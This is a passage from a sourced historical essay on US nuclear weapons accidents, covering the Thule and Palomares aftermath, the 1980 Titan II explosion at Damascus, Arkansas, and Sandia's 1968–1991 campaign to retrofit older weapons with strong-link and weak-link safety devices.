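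The suspicion had some basis. Six days after the crash, SAC's team on the ice reported convincing evidence that "at least three" of the bombs had exploded. A July document ordered officials not to tell foreigners that a small submersible would be looking for an "object or missing weapon part," and the submersible searched the seabed in August. The Copenhagen Post's *Broken Arrow meets Erin Brockovich in Thulegate at chemotherapists now* (2016) calls this evidence compelling.

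Christensen's best reply is that searchers recovered all four bombs' tritium reservoirs from the ice. Each bomb carried its reservoir in its tail, so the supposedly missing bomb must have broken up. M. H. Maggelet, a retired Air Force weapons technician, reached the same conclusion in a comment on the Archive's 2013 post, citing AEC messages about the recovery.

His second argument is weaker. Searchers found pieces equal to 94 percent by weight of three bombs' second stages. Christensen compares the bombs to four identical glass vases dropped on the ice in a snowstorm. Someone who sweeps up nearly three vases' worth of glass, and can match fragments to only three vases, should not conclude that the fourth is whole. But that much glass, about 70 percent of the total, could be most of every vase or nearly all of three and none of the fourth. Christensen thinks the second possibility is unlikely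 because the wreckage scattered so widely. The reservoirs rule out an intact bomb in any case, but they don't rule out a large missing piece.

He believes the submersible was in fact looking for such a piece, the uranium core of a second stage. He estimates that it was a rod or pipe, perhaps 50 centimeters long. The searchers never found it.

Secrecy about the plutonium had helped to keep the rumor going. In 1968 the United States told Danish scientists that the accident involved about 6 kilograms. Readers of standard reference works believed that each of the four bombs needed that much, so they asked where the other 18 kilograms had gone. In 1988 Danish health officials went to Washington to ask how much the bombs had contained. A State Department official told them they were about as likely to find out as all the oxygen in the room was to collect in one corner. Christensen used three figures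 from the handwritten minutes of a 1968 meeting to estimate the total at about 7.5 kilograms, or less than 2 per bomb. This meant that the official figure, which hardly anyone had believed for forty years, was roughly right.

### Could the crash have looked like an attack?

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan pointed to a different danger, that an accident to the bomber might itself look like an attack. The bomber was there to monitor Thule's radar station, which was built to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell SAC headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it.

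Documents released by the Archive confirm the bomber's purpose, although the official note on the crash describes the mission only as "routine."

It is harder to judge whether an accident could have disabled the radar. The bomber crashed miles from the base, and the official summaries mention no damage to the station. But the patrol kept a bomber in the area at all times, and Thule was where a crew in trouble would try to land. After the crew bailed out, nobody was steering the bomber, and it might have crashed closer to the base.

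If the bomber had hit the station, headquarters would have lost the radar and the observer at the same moment. The arrangement suited a power cut or a broken cable, because the crew could look down and report that the base was still standing. It failed if one event removed both sources of information, much as one faulty schedule defeated several checks at Minot. A distress call might have cleared up the confusion, and the crew at Thule had some time before they bailed out, but they lost electrical power. At Palomares, the crew of a second tanker nearby saw fireballs, could not reach the missing aircraft by radio, and at first did not know what had happened.

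A nuclear explosion at the station would have been far more alarming than silence. The high explosive went off in six bombs of the same type, including the two at Palomares, without any nuclear yield, which is how a one-point-safe weapon should behave. This is some reassurance, but six is a small number. Even if each explosion had a 10 percent chance of producing a nuclear yield, six explosions would produce none about half the time. These results also do not rule out an electrical fault of the kind feared at Goldsboro, which might begin, for example, with a fire that cuts an aircraft's power.

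The last step, from a false alarm to a war, is the most speculative. Someone would have had to order retaliation over events at a single station before anyone could reach Thule by other means. Carlson's 1959 survey had warned of this danger, but its probability cannot be soundly estimated, and much would have depended on whether the two countries were already in a crisis. Sagan's argument exposes a flaw in the arrangement even without that step. SAC had sent the bomber to help it recognize false alarms, but doing so created a new way for one to occur, which engineers who studied only the bombs would not have found.

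### Why airborne alert ended in 1968

The Defense Department's accident list gives three reasons for ending airborne alert: the accidents, particularly these two; the rising cost of the flights; and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly, which took over some of the bombers' most urgent work.

If the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had been the deciding factor, the flights should have ended after Goldsboro, where a single switch prevented one. The weapons' safety features did better at Palomares and Thule, and Place and colleagues called their performance at Palomares "reassuring." The new problem was plutonium contamination. Of the 32 accidents on the official list, only these two spread nuclear material widely.

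Missiles and cost explain why the Pentagon could stop the flights in 1968. In January 1961 it had few long-range missiles ready to fire, and bombers already in the air were a hedge against a surprise attack. But the missile force had grown over several years, so its growth does not explain why the flights ended just after Thule. According to the National Security Archive, senior defense officials had been trying to end the program for years, and the crash gave them their opportunity.

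Allied anger alone was not enough to stop the flights either. SAC continued them for two more years after Spain closed its air space to nuclear weapons in 1966. Denmark's objections had a more direct effect because they threatened the patrol over Thule and ultimately the base. The telegram of January 27, less than a week after the crash, stated that no American strategic aircraft were then flying over Greenland.

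These accidents were also harder to play down because they happened abroad. According to *H-bomb lost in Spain*, a History.com article, Palomares received far more publicity than a dozen or so similar crashes inside the United States. The Goldsboro story had faded within days. A foreign government could keep asking questions and refuse permission to fly, but North Carolina could not do either effectively.

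The flights most likely ended because missiles and cost had made them dispensable, and after Thule SAC could no longer defend them against opponents in the Pentagon. Engineering evidence probably had little effect on the timing. It may have mattered earlier, since Goldsboro had alarmed McNamara, who remained secretary of defense until shortly after Thule.

The two accidents also led to a review of weapon safety and new design standards in 1968. SAC still kept some of its bombers on nuclear alert on the ground.

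In 1985 the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs sought its own lessons from both accidents by commissioning a history from James Miller, a department historian. In the foreword, Colonel Michael Seaton wrote that overseas deployments were a "fact of life" and that the damage to national security from the next accident would depend largely on how well the two governments managed the emergency. This was sensible advice for an embassy, but it took the risk of another accident as given. The department released most of the history only after an appeal, with two passages about Thule still missing.

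### The veterans and the land

Place and colleagues wrote that the medical staff at Palomares treated no cases of hazardous radiation exposure. So many detectors were broken that it was difficult to establish afterwards how much plutonium any one man had breathed in. Air Force Medicine's *Palomares* collects the service's attempts to estimate doses for the men at both sites, including its 2014 change to worst-case ranges.

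Veterans who believed the work had made them ill had to argue over these estimates. In December 2019 a US court recognized their exposure at Palomares, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Un tribunal de EEUU reconoce la radiación de militares tras el accidente* (2019). Congress went further in August 2022 with the PACT Act, a law on toxic exposure in military service. It treats participants in either clean-up as radiation-exposed veterans, so those with a listed cancer no longer have to prove their dose.

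The land at Palomares has gone longer without a full cleanup. Spanish scientists completed a survey in 2009, and the authorities then fenced off much of the affected area. The Leader, an English-language newspaper in Spain, reports that the plan is to treat about 50,000 cubic meters of soil and reduce it to about 6,000 cubic meters of waste. The Americans removed only about 1,000 cubic meters in 1966.

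Spain wants the United States to take the waste. In October 2015 the two governments signed a statement of intent to negotiate a binding agreement, but the talks stalled after Donald Trump took office, and repeated political deadlock in Spain added to the delay. The environmental group Ecologistas en Acción went to court to make Spain's nuclear regulator carry out the clean-up, but in November 2022 the Supreme Court held that the regulator was not responsible for it. The Diplomat in Spain (2024) reported that the European Court of Human Rights would examine a complaint in which the group says that people and livestock still cross contaminated ground outside the fence.

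The Spanish regulator, CSN, maintains that monitoring has found no illness caused by the accident, and the European Commission has called the contamination of the air, water, soil and crops "acceptable." Those findings concern the exposure of people living there now, not whether it is safe to disturb the soil, as any building or farming on the closed land would. In December 2025 the CSN (2025) was still sending formal decisions about a pipeline at Palomares to the government research center that manages the site. A month later, in *Palomares*, the American chemist Michael Ketterer (2026) marked the sixtieth anniversary with an article about the plutonium. Neither government had by then announced a binding agreement to remove it.

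## The Titan II explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980

Long-range missiles helped make airborne alert unnecessary, but they had accidents too. The largest American missile, the Titan II, stood in 54 silos, 18 each in Arkansas, Arizona and Kansas. Its nine-megaton warhead was about 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missiles*, crews had to raise and fuel earlier missiles before launching them, which could take twenty minutes, whereas a Titan II could launch from inside its silo in less than a minute. It could do this because its propellants stayed inside it while it was on alert. As with sealed-pit weapons, this readiness required keeping the dangerous ingredients together at all times.

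The Titan II's fuel and oxidizer ignite on contact. In the first stage, the oxidizer tank sat directly above the fuel tank, with the second stage and the warhead on top of both.

### The dropped socket

On the evening of September 18, 1980, two airmen went down into Launch Complex 374-7, a silo among farms about three miles north of Damascus, to work on the pressure in the missile's second-stage oxidizer tank. The Air Force had recently begun requiring a torque wrench for this job. According to *AMC Heritage* (2020), an article in the Air Force magazine The Mobility Forum, the men had left theirs in the truck and used a ratchet instead. One of them, David Powell, later said he was already below ground in his protective suit when he noticed it was missing. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era* reports that Ken Grunewald, a former Titan II crew commander, told a tour group the substitute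 was a wrench people had been using as a doorstop.

At about 6:30 p.m. the socket came off the ratchet and dropped through the gap between the work platform and the missile. It fell about 66 feet, bounced off the missile's mount, and punctured the first-stage fuel tank. The socket probably weighed 8.75 pounds, not the three pounds given in early news reports. The higher figure comes from the National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex 374-7 Site* (2000), the form that nominated the silo for the National Register of Historic Places. The form misdates the accident by two days, but it draws on the missile wing's own histories.

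The leak could destroy the missile in two ways. Fuel vapor was filling the silo, and any spark might ignite it. The fuel tank was also losing the fuel and pressure that helped it support the rest of the missile. If it buckled, the upper part of the missile would fall, and the oxidizer tank might break open over the leaking fuel.

### Eight and a half hours

The Air Force telephoned Arkansas's emergency services office at 6:43 p.m. It had seemed confident about the leak, according to a television report from the following night that KUAF (2025), a public radio station, has rebroadcast. The commander of the missile wing at Little Rock formed a team of specialists to handle the emergency, but the decisions went up to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska, where the vice commander, Lieutenant General Lloyd Leavitt, took charge. Grunewald, who was in the command center there that night,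 recalled that the country's leading missile experts had no checklist for what was happening and that it "was not a pretty sight."

By 9 p.m. the Air Force had pulled everyone out of the complex, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. This protected the crew but left nobody to read the instruments in the control center or unlock the doors. About an hour later, more than three hours after the socket fell, security police began evacuating the neighbors.

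The response to an earlier leak at the same silo had been faster. On the morning of January 27, 1978, a crew arriving for duty saw vapor rising from an oxidizer trailer. Within half an hour, the wing's specialists had told the crew inside to cut the power to the trailer's heaters. A helicopter crew then reported a cloud 3,000 feet long drifting across the highway. The specialists immediately had the sheriff's department close the road and asked for the area to be evacuated, including an elementary school. Technicians cooled the trailer with water and tightened its cover. Four civilians went to the hospital. The specialists succeeded in directing the work from a distance because the trailer was above ground, where a helicopter crew could see it. In 1980 the leak was behind blast doors, and commanders could learn about it only by sending people back in.

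Airmen Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin went in first, on orders. They cut through the security fence and broke open the steel door at the entrance with a crowbar and other tools. At the first blast door they connected a hand pump to force back the locking pins, but their breathing air was running low and their superiors called them out. Senior Airman David Livingston and Sergeant Jeff Kennedy replaced them. The fuel vapor reached the top of their detectors' range.

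Accounts differ on what happened next. In some, commanders ordered the team back in to switch on an exhaust fan to clear the vapor, Livingston went down to do it, and an electrical arc in the fan probably ignited the vapor. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas reports that both men were at the surface, where they had just sat down to wait for instructions. The National Park Service's form, which summarizes the conclusions of the two Air Force investigation boards, does not identify the source of the spark.

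The missile exploded at about 3 a.m. The blast threw the silo's 740-ton door some 200 feet into the air, and it landed about 600 feet away. A partly full glass of Coca-Cola did not spill in the control center, which was deep underground and mounted to absorb shock. The blast threw Kennedy 150 feet and broke his leg. Livingston lay in the rubble for some time before rescuers found him, and he died later that day. Twenty-one other people were hurt.

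Throughout the night, the people with the authority to act were hundreds of miles from the silo, and the people at the silo had to wait for their permission. After the crew left the control center, nobody on site or elsewhere could continuously monitor the vapor and tank pressures, and each attempt to check them exposed two more men to the vapor. A local commander could have acted sooner, but he would have had the same bad options, so it is hard to say whether he would have saved the missile.

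### What the Air Force would not confirm

The explosion also threw the warhead out of the silo. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas reports that it landed about 100 feet from the entry gate. Grunewald said it flew 200 feet into a ditch. The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*, a university web page, gives 600 feet, a figure it takes from the Center for Defense Information, a research group that often criticized the Pentagon. The first two figures could both be right, since one is measured from the gate and the other presumably from the silo. The 600-foot figure may come from confusion with the silo door, which landed about that far away.

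For the first days, the Air Force would not admit to local officials that there was a warhead. Carl Stobaugh, sheriff of neighboring Conway County, learned from military radio traffic that the blast had thrown the warhead several hundred feet, according to an Associated Press report in The Press, *N-warhead blown clear* (1980). Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas for a state party convention, could not get a clear answer from the Air Force either, according to the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's exhibit *Countdown to Disaster*. Strategic Air Command kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying the warhead's presence even after Defense Department officials had confirmed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department* quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown as saying on television that the warhead had never been outside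 the Air Force's "security control."

The exhibit dates the warhead's discovery to several days after the explosion. That is unlikely, because the explosion was on a Friday morning and by Saturday night Stobaugh had already heard that the Air Force was working on the warhead where it lay. The exhibit may give the time of the warhead's removal instead.

The policy concealed almost nothing at Damascus, whatever use it had overseas. The silos were known targets, and a missile on alert obviously had a warhead. The people trying to decide how far away was safe were the ones who lacked information. 501 Life's *Titan II anniversary* reports that more than 1,400 residents of three counties left their homes for about 12 hours, until officials determined that no nuclear material had escaped. A dozen or more vehicles with reporters and camera crews were parked along the highway when the missile exploded.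 Steve Taylor, a 20-year-old police reporter, recalled that nobody had warned them an explosion was possible. As the fumes reached them, an airman took off his gas mask, told them to get as far away as they could, and put the mask back on.

A congressional inquiry recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the policy of neither confirming nor denying.

### A reprimand and a medal

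The Air Force's two investigation boards attributed the accident to human error and praised the silo and the warhead. Four days after the explosion, Air Force Secretary Hans Mark announced an independent committee to review the whole Titan II system. The committee reported in January 1981 that the system was still reliable "but unforgiving," and that human mistakes, not mechanical faults, had caused every fatal accident at a Titan II site.

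The word "unforgiving" amounts to an admission that the design left little room for error. Airmen handling heavy tools on high platforms will eventually drop one. In August 1979, a falling metal rod had hit a circuit breaker in another Arkansas silo, near Heber Springs, and started a fire that nearly destroyed the missile. The wrong wrench may explain why the socket fell at Damascus, but it does not explain why there was a gap for it to fall through or why it could puncture a fuel tank. Normal accident theory, the argument that tightly connected systems turn small errors into disasters, was partly a response to findings like these, which attribute the error to a person without faulting the design.

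By December 1980 the Air Force had replaced a colonel over the accident. The press at first treated Kennedy as a hero, but early in 1981 the Air Force gave him a letter of reprimand for his first entry into the complex, which he had made against an order to stay away. Some accounts call Hukle and Devlin the first men to enter, presumably because theirs was the first entry that commanders had ordered. In May 1981 the Air Force awarded the Airman's Medal for heroism to Kennedy, Hukle, Devlin and two other airmen, and posthumously to Livingston.

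The two decisions are not strictly contradictory, because a man can disobey one order and then act bravely under another. But Kennedy was reprimanded for going in without permission, when going in was the only way to learn anything about the tank after the evacuation, and commanders later sent four men in for that reason.

### The missile's record

An earlier Titan II accident in Arkansas killed more people than the one at Damascus. On August 9, 1965, construction workers were strengthening a silo near Searcy against Soviet attack. The Air Force had removed the warhead but left the fully fueled missile in place. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)* explains that a welder accidentally hit a hydraulic hose with his welding rod, and the spraying fluid caught fire. The fire consumed the oxygen in the silo and killed 53 of the 55 men working there. The two survivors escaped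 along a passage to the control center, one of them by running through the flames. Most of the others headed for the ladder. Time's *Disasters* reported that two men got stuck in a narrow section and blocked everyone behind them.

The missile was still in danger after the fire was out. The silo had lost power, which stopped the air conditioning, and the temperature rose to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, ten degrees above the oxidizer's boiling point. The temperature then fell before anything burst. Investigators again blamed human error, though they also cited poor ventilation, the lack of other exits, and an elevator without its own power supply. The Air Force later moved the missile to Complex 374-7, where it exploded fifteen years after the Searcy fire.

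In August 1978 an oxidizer leak killed two airmen and injured about thirty people at a silo in Rock, Kansas. A news report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, describes the death of a Staff Sergeant Thomas. He reportedly saw two coworkers sprayed when a safety valve broke, and jumped down to try to stop the leak. The pressurized gas apparently got through his protective suit.

The Air Force acknowledged 125 incidents at Titan II sites between 1975 and 1979, which the Christian Science Monitor calls leaks and the Center for Defense Information calls accidents. That is about 25 a year among 54 missiles, or roughly one per missile every two years. The Center added ten more leaks and accidents in Arkansas between March 1979 and September 1980, and wrote that leaks were increasing as the missiles' seals corroded. Its figures do not show an increase, because Arkansas had a third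 of the missiles and would have had about twelve incidents in those eighteen months at the earlier national rate. The seals may still have been getting worse, since the totals do not show how serious each leak was or whether both counts used the same definition.

According to UALR's exhibit, a group of airmen met anonymously with civilian officials in 1980 because they feared for their lives and thought the Air Force was not taking the danger seriously. The missile exploded before those officials could act. The House and Senate armed services committees had also received a report on the missile's physical condition about seven months before the explosion.

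In *The Sleeping Giant*, a history thesis on the missiles in Arkansas and Kansas, Anthony (2018) argues that officials understood the dangers of living near a silo but refused to inform neighbors and workers properly. Neighbors could see the leaks, and some had breathed in fumes from one in 1978. But a family living a third of a mile from the silo had no way to judge whether white vapor over the fence meant a routine repair or a reason to evacuate. On the evening of the accident, Ralph and Reba Jo Parish, whose farm surrounded the complex, drove past and saw white smoke and a red warning light. A state trooper advised them to leave.

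### Why the Titan II stayed, and when it went

The Air Force had planned to replace the Titan II in 1971 with the Minuteman, whose solid fuel is safer because it cannot leak. But the Titan II had become useful in arms negotiations. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Henry Kissinger offered in 1972 to scrap the Titans if the Soviet Union reduced its force of very large SS-9 missiles. The Soviets refused, and the Titans stayed in service.

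The Titan II also carried a larger payload than any other American missile. The 54 Titans were only 5 percent of the country's 1,054 land-based missiles but carried about a third of the total payload. They were accurate enough only for large targets such as cities and industrial areas, so the Air Force did not need them to hit Soviet silos. Retiring them without an agreement would have greatly reduced the total payload, which both governments counted, and the United States would have received nothing in return. The military case for any single Titan II was weak, but that did not make the missile less dangerous to its crew and the people living nearby.

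The explosion did not immediately change this. Congress and Mark's committee both found the system reliable. The Air Force was still repairing the damaged silo at Rock and planned to return it to service in September 1982. But it decided against rebuilding Complex 374-7, which would have cost an estimated $225 million, and eventually sealed it with soil, gravel and broken concrete.

On September 24, 1981, the Reagan administration announced that it would retire the Titan II, citing safety, cost, and a preference for newer and more precise weapons. The administration was expanding the nuclear arsenal at the time, so retiring an old missile did not mean giving up nuclear strength. The last Titan II silo, near Judsonia, Arkansas, went off alert in 1987. The explosion had made the missile's safety a national issue, but the danger had been clear since at least 1978, and the government kept the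 Titan II until it had a plan to replace it with something better.

### Could the warhead have exploded?

The National Park Service's form describes the warhead, a W-53, as damaged but basically intact, with no detectable leak of radioactive material. Its high explosive did not detonate. Even if it had, contamination on the scale of Palomares would have been unlikely because the W-53's core, according to Eric Schlosser, was enriched uranium, which is much less dangerous to inhale than plutonium.

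The dispute is over whether the accident could have caused a full nuclear explosion. Mark argued at the time that a warhead could go off only after a carefully ordered series of events, and that even a worse fire would be more likely to interrupt the series than to complete it. Military leaders also said that somebody in the control center had to operate a safety switch first, and nobody had. According to UALR's exhibit, a safety engineer who had worked on the Titan II disagreed, believing that extreme heat or other unpredictable conditions could easily have overpowered that one switch.

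Schlosser built his book *Command and Control* around the Damascus accident and subtitled it, in part, "the Illusion of Safety." He shares the engineer's worry and thinks luck accounts for much of the country's record. Grunewald, who was at headquarters that night, recommended the book to his tour group, saying it had everything they could want to know. He then told them that the warhead had been "benign" and "never in danger of detonating." He evidently accepts Schlosser's account of the night but rejects the conclusion that the warhead was close to exploding.

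Their disagreement resembles the one over Goldsboro, which was also about whether a switch that crews controlled could close without them. There is less evidence about Damascus. Bickelman had recorded which parts of each Goldsboro bomb operated, while the Defense Department's summary of Damascus states only that searchers recovered the reentry vehicle, the cone containing the warhead, intact. The summary does not support UALR's opening line that a nuclear explosion almost destroyed Arkansas, because nothing in it suggests that the warhead had begun to arm. Nor does it support Grunewald's "never", since a warhead can survive one accident in good condition and still have a dangerous weakness.

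The way the missile exploded may have helped prevent a nuclear detonation. The blast tore the warhead loose, so stray signals from the silo's wiring could no longer reach it, and threw it away from the burning fuel. If the missile had collapsed instead, the warhead might have fallen into the silo and stayed in the fire. Sandia's engineers had already warned the government about what a fire could do to the electrical safeguards in this family of weapons. The accident did little to test that warning because the warhead landed clear of the flames.

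## The campaign to make old weapons safe, 1968 to 1991

By the time the missile exploded at Damascus, engineers at Sandia had been warning the government for almost six years about weapons already in service. They knew how to build safer ones, but repairing or retiring the old ones took until the end of the Cold War, largely because the engineers and the government disagreed about how much proof of danger they should need before fixing a weapon. The dispute grew out of limits that the Defense Department set in 1968, after Palomares and Thule.

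### The limits of 1968

On March 14, 1968, Carl Walske wrote to the AEC with limits on the chance that a bomb or warhead would explode before anyone sent it the signal to arm. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Pentagon dealt with the AEC. In a normal environment (the storage, handling and flight a weapon was built for), the chance could not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, it could not exceed one in a million per accident. In April he set the limit for one-point safety at a one-in-a-million chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT. Designers had to meet that limit without a mechanical safing device. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces his wording.

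The National Security Archive, summarizing R. N. Brodie's 1987 history, instead gives a single limit of one in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The two versions are close. If 10,000 weapons each have a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding over a 20-year life, the chance that any of them explodes in those 20 years is one in 100,000, or one in two million a year. The official list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year, which at Walske's limit adds roughly one in a million a year, for a total of about 1.5 in a million. The total would be higher if a crash with four bombs aboard counted as four exposures, which Walske's wording seems to allow.

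Walske's main limits covered component failures only "in the absence of any input signals" except specified ones, such as those for monitoring the weapon. At Goldsboro, the engineers had worried about 28 volts from a disintegrating aircraft reaching the arming line. Such a current is an input signal, so the standard, read literally, did not require designers to protect against it. By September 1974 Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons division, was suggesting that future weapons should have to meet the limits even when stray signals reached them.

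### Strong links and weak links

Sandia began a program in 1968 to work out how a weapon could meet such limits in an accident. William Stevens became the first head of its nuclear safety department. A study called Project Crescent looked for the features of a "supersafe" bomb that could fly on airborne alert. The engineers tested weapon parts by burning and crushing them.

Fire turned out to defeat ordinary safety switches in several ways. It chars the plastic in a circuit board, and charred plastic can conduct electricity. It also melts solder, which can run into a gap and bridge it. Either way, current may bypass a switch that is still set to "safe." A stray current can also turn the older kind of switch out of the "safe" position.

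The engineers enclosed the parts that fire the detonators in metal cases that keep outside electricity away. Sandia calls the enclosed space the exclusion region. Arming power still has to get in, so the cases have small openings, and devices called strong links block the current until each receives the right input. One strong link responds only to a coded signal that the crew sends on purpose. Another responds only to the motion of a real flight, such as the spin or trajectory of a falling bomb. The weapon cannot arm until both have closed.

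The coded signal, or unique signal, is a pattern that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A signal of 24 pulses, each either long or short, would have about 17 million possible patterns, and a broken wire touching a live one would normally produce a steady current or a few random bursts, not one particular sequence. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because it is meant to distinguish a crew's action from an accident. A PAL is still needed to keep out people without authority, and the Pentagon later asked for both devices in the same bombs.

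A hot enough fire will eventually destroy the strong links too, so the designers put a weak link in the same region. The weak link is a part that the weapon cannot fire without, such as a capacitor, chosen because it fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links do. By the time the strong links fail, the weapon should already be unable to fire. The parts have to sit close together, or the fire might reach a strong link while the weak link was still cool. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls the principles isolation (the barrier), incompatibility (the unique signal) and inoperability (the weak link).

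Tests and analysis made the engineers confident that one strong link would fail in only one accident in a thousand. Two independent links would then both fail in one accident in a million, which is Walske's limit. As with two people checking each other's work, this calculation is wrong if a single cause can defeat both. Making the links respond to different inputs removes some common causes, and the weak link protects against the most obvious remaining one, extreme heat.

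Sandia had developed the system by 1972, and it entered service in 1977 on a new version of the B61 bomb. The House Armed Services Committee's report describes it as "relatively simple and inexpensive."

### A safer explosive and what it weighed

Strong links cannot stop a crash from setting off the high explosive and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares. To prevent this, the laboratories turned to insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to detonate by accident. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300 and withstands about four times as much shock pressure. In an aircraft fire or crash, conventional explosive will probably go off and the insensitive kind will probably not.

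Insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, however, so a designer needs roughly 50 percent more of it to do the same work. This is a serious problem in an artillery shell, which has to fit a barrel six or eight inches wide, but matters little in a large bomb. The first weapons with insensitive explosive entered the stockpile in 1979. Some later weapons also had a fire-resistant pit, a core that can contain its molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel.

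The trade-off was clearest in the Navy's Trident II missile, which carried eight W88 warheads when fully loaded. In 1983 officials calculated that using insensitive explosive would mean giving up a modest amount of yield in each warhead, perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or one of the eight warheads. They chose conventional explosive because they thought the safety gain was almost insignificant for a missile kept on a submarine or at an isolated base.

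Their argument was weakest for the loading of missiles. The designers had arranged the warheads around the third-stage rocket motor to save space, and that motor used a propellant that can detonate. The Navy loaded missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached. If a crane dropped a missile, the motor might explode and drive fragments into several warheads from the side. A propellant that is far harder to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

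### Fowler's letter

New designs did not make the old weapons safer. Robert Peurifoy, whom PBS's *The Accident Report* describes as Sandia's leading advocate for weapon safety, joined the laboratory in 1952 and became its director of weapon development in 1973. After reading the accident reports, he required strong and weak links in every new design and urged his superior, Glenn Fowler, to press for changes to the existing stockpile. Some of Sandia's managers objected that asking for repairs would imply the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

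Fowler put the warning in writing on November 15, 1974, in a secret letter to General Graves. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter and the correspondence that followed. Fowler explained that most of the weapons carried by aircraft dated from a time when planners expected them to stay in storage bunkers, apart from a little transport. In the early 1960s the Air Force began keeping them on alert, on runways and in the air, but nobody redesigned them for that use. He attached a summary of incidents since 1961 in which faults had affected bombs or their control equipment, including cases where the ready-safe switch had operated.

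Fowler concluded that every aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short of the current requirements for accidents, including the SRAM, a short-range missile that bombers carried to attack Soviet air defenses. The SRAM's warhead entered the stockpile in 1972, four years after Walske's letter, but had apparently been built to requirements written in 1967. Fowler asked the AEC, over the next ten years, to retire seven types of weapon or refit them with two independent safety devices, and to replace several others.

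Fowler's polite letter gave officials a written list of weapons that the responsible laboratory considered inadequate, though it did not estimate the chance of an explosion. Peurifoy later recalled anger in Washington, and he thought people were angry because nobody could now claim not to have known about the problem.

### "Do more studies"

The Defense Department and the AEC's successor reviewed the safety of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie, the reviewers could not predict, for any weapon, the point at which certain accidents would produce a nuclear detonation, or calculate "how 'unsafe' a weapon was."

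Because no weapon had exploded by accident, senior officials decided it was acceptable to "do more studies" and let the stockpile improve as better weapons arrived, rather than replace everything. Brodie's colleagues found this "laissez-faire" approach disturbing.

A few dozen accidents without a nuclear explosion could not justify that much confidence. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below one in a million would take about three million such accidents. But the engineers could not show that the risk was high either. They knew some ways a fire might arm a weapon, but not how often fires would do so. The officials treated that ignorance as a reason to wait, while Sandia thought that keeping a weapon on alert required evidence that it was safe.

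The military had its own reasons to worry about an explosion. A planning paper of April 1975 asked readers to "visualize the possible consequences to our alert posture" if an accident produced a nuclear yield. It warned that neglecting safety would lead to restrictions on the nuclear forces, much as Carlson had feared in 1959. The paper also recommended simplifying a stockpile of some sixty weapon types and modifications, each of which needed its own maintenance and training.

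In November 1977 Peurifoy circulated a draft study by Brodie that proposed specific remedies. Some required no new hardware. The Air Force could stop loading the Genie, a nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers, onto fighters in peacetime, and could train using warheads with the nuclear material removed. It could also take the B53, a very large bomb, off normal alert. Other weapons would need refitting in the field or rebuilding at the factory. Sandia's studies identified four weapons for "time urgent" attention: the Genie, the B53, the B28 bomb and the Nike-Hercules, an Army anti-aircraft missile.

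The Department of Energy, by then responsible for the laboratories, turned these proposals into an eleven-year program. James Wade, who held Walske's old post, replied for the Pentagon on March 20, 1979. He strongly supported the goal and accepted many of the changes, but attached conditions to several.

| Weapon | Sandia's request, 1974 | Pentagon's answer, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| B28 bomb | Replace | Refit one version as an interim measure |
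| Early B61 bombs | Retire or refit | Rebuild, starting in fiscal 1983 |
| Genie | Retire or refit | Refit, subject to a study of cost and feasibility |
| B53 bomb | Retire or refit | Refit, subject to a study of cost and feasibility |
| B57 bomb, tactical use | Replace | No change; B61s to take over its alert duty |
| SRAM | Retire or refit | No change while studies continue |

Wade also accepted a refit for the W-53, the Titan II's warhead, but left the final decision to an Air Force review. The work was apparently due to start in fiscal 1981, which began less than two weeks after the explosion at Damascus.

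### The case for waiting

The Pentagon had some practical reasons for resisting the refits. The plants that would rebuild old bombs were also making new ones, and the Department of Energy itself warned that they would have little capacity to spare. New bombs had the safety features and better military performance, so spending on them could look like the more efficient way to make the stockpile safe. An expensive refit for a weapon due to retire in a few years might protect the public for only a short time.

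Safety measures could also make a weapon less useful. When the department proposed keeping the B54, a nuclear demolition charge, in a locked steel container, the Pentagon answered that this would add weight and complexity. Commanders had long worried that extra components would make weapons less reliable. Brodie's cheapest remedies for the Genie and the B53 meant accepting lower readiness. Pentagon policy in the 1980s was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements," which gave the services considerable discretion to decide what those requirements were.

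Some outsiders have also doubted that the improvements were worth much. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review by a New Mexico group that opposes nuclear weapons, argues that safety upgrades bring several orders of magnitude less benefit per dollar than other federal safety spending. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress by the Livermore physicist Kidder, calls the nuclear safety record "perfect." The Study Group wrote in the mid-1990s, after many of the worst weapons were gone. Its calculation also requires an estimate of how likely an accidental explosion is, which the reviewers of the 1970s said they could not produce for the older designs.

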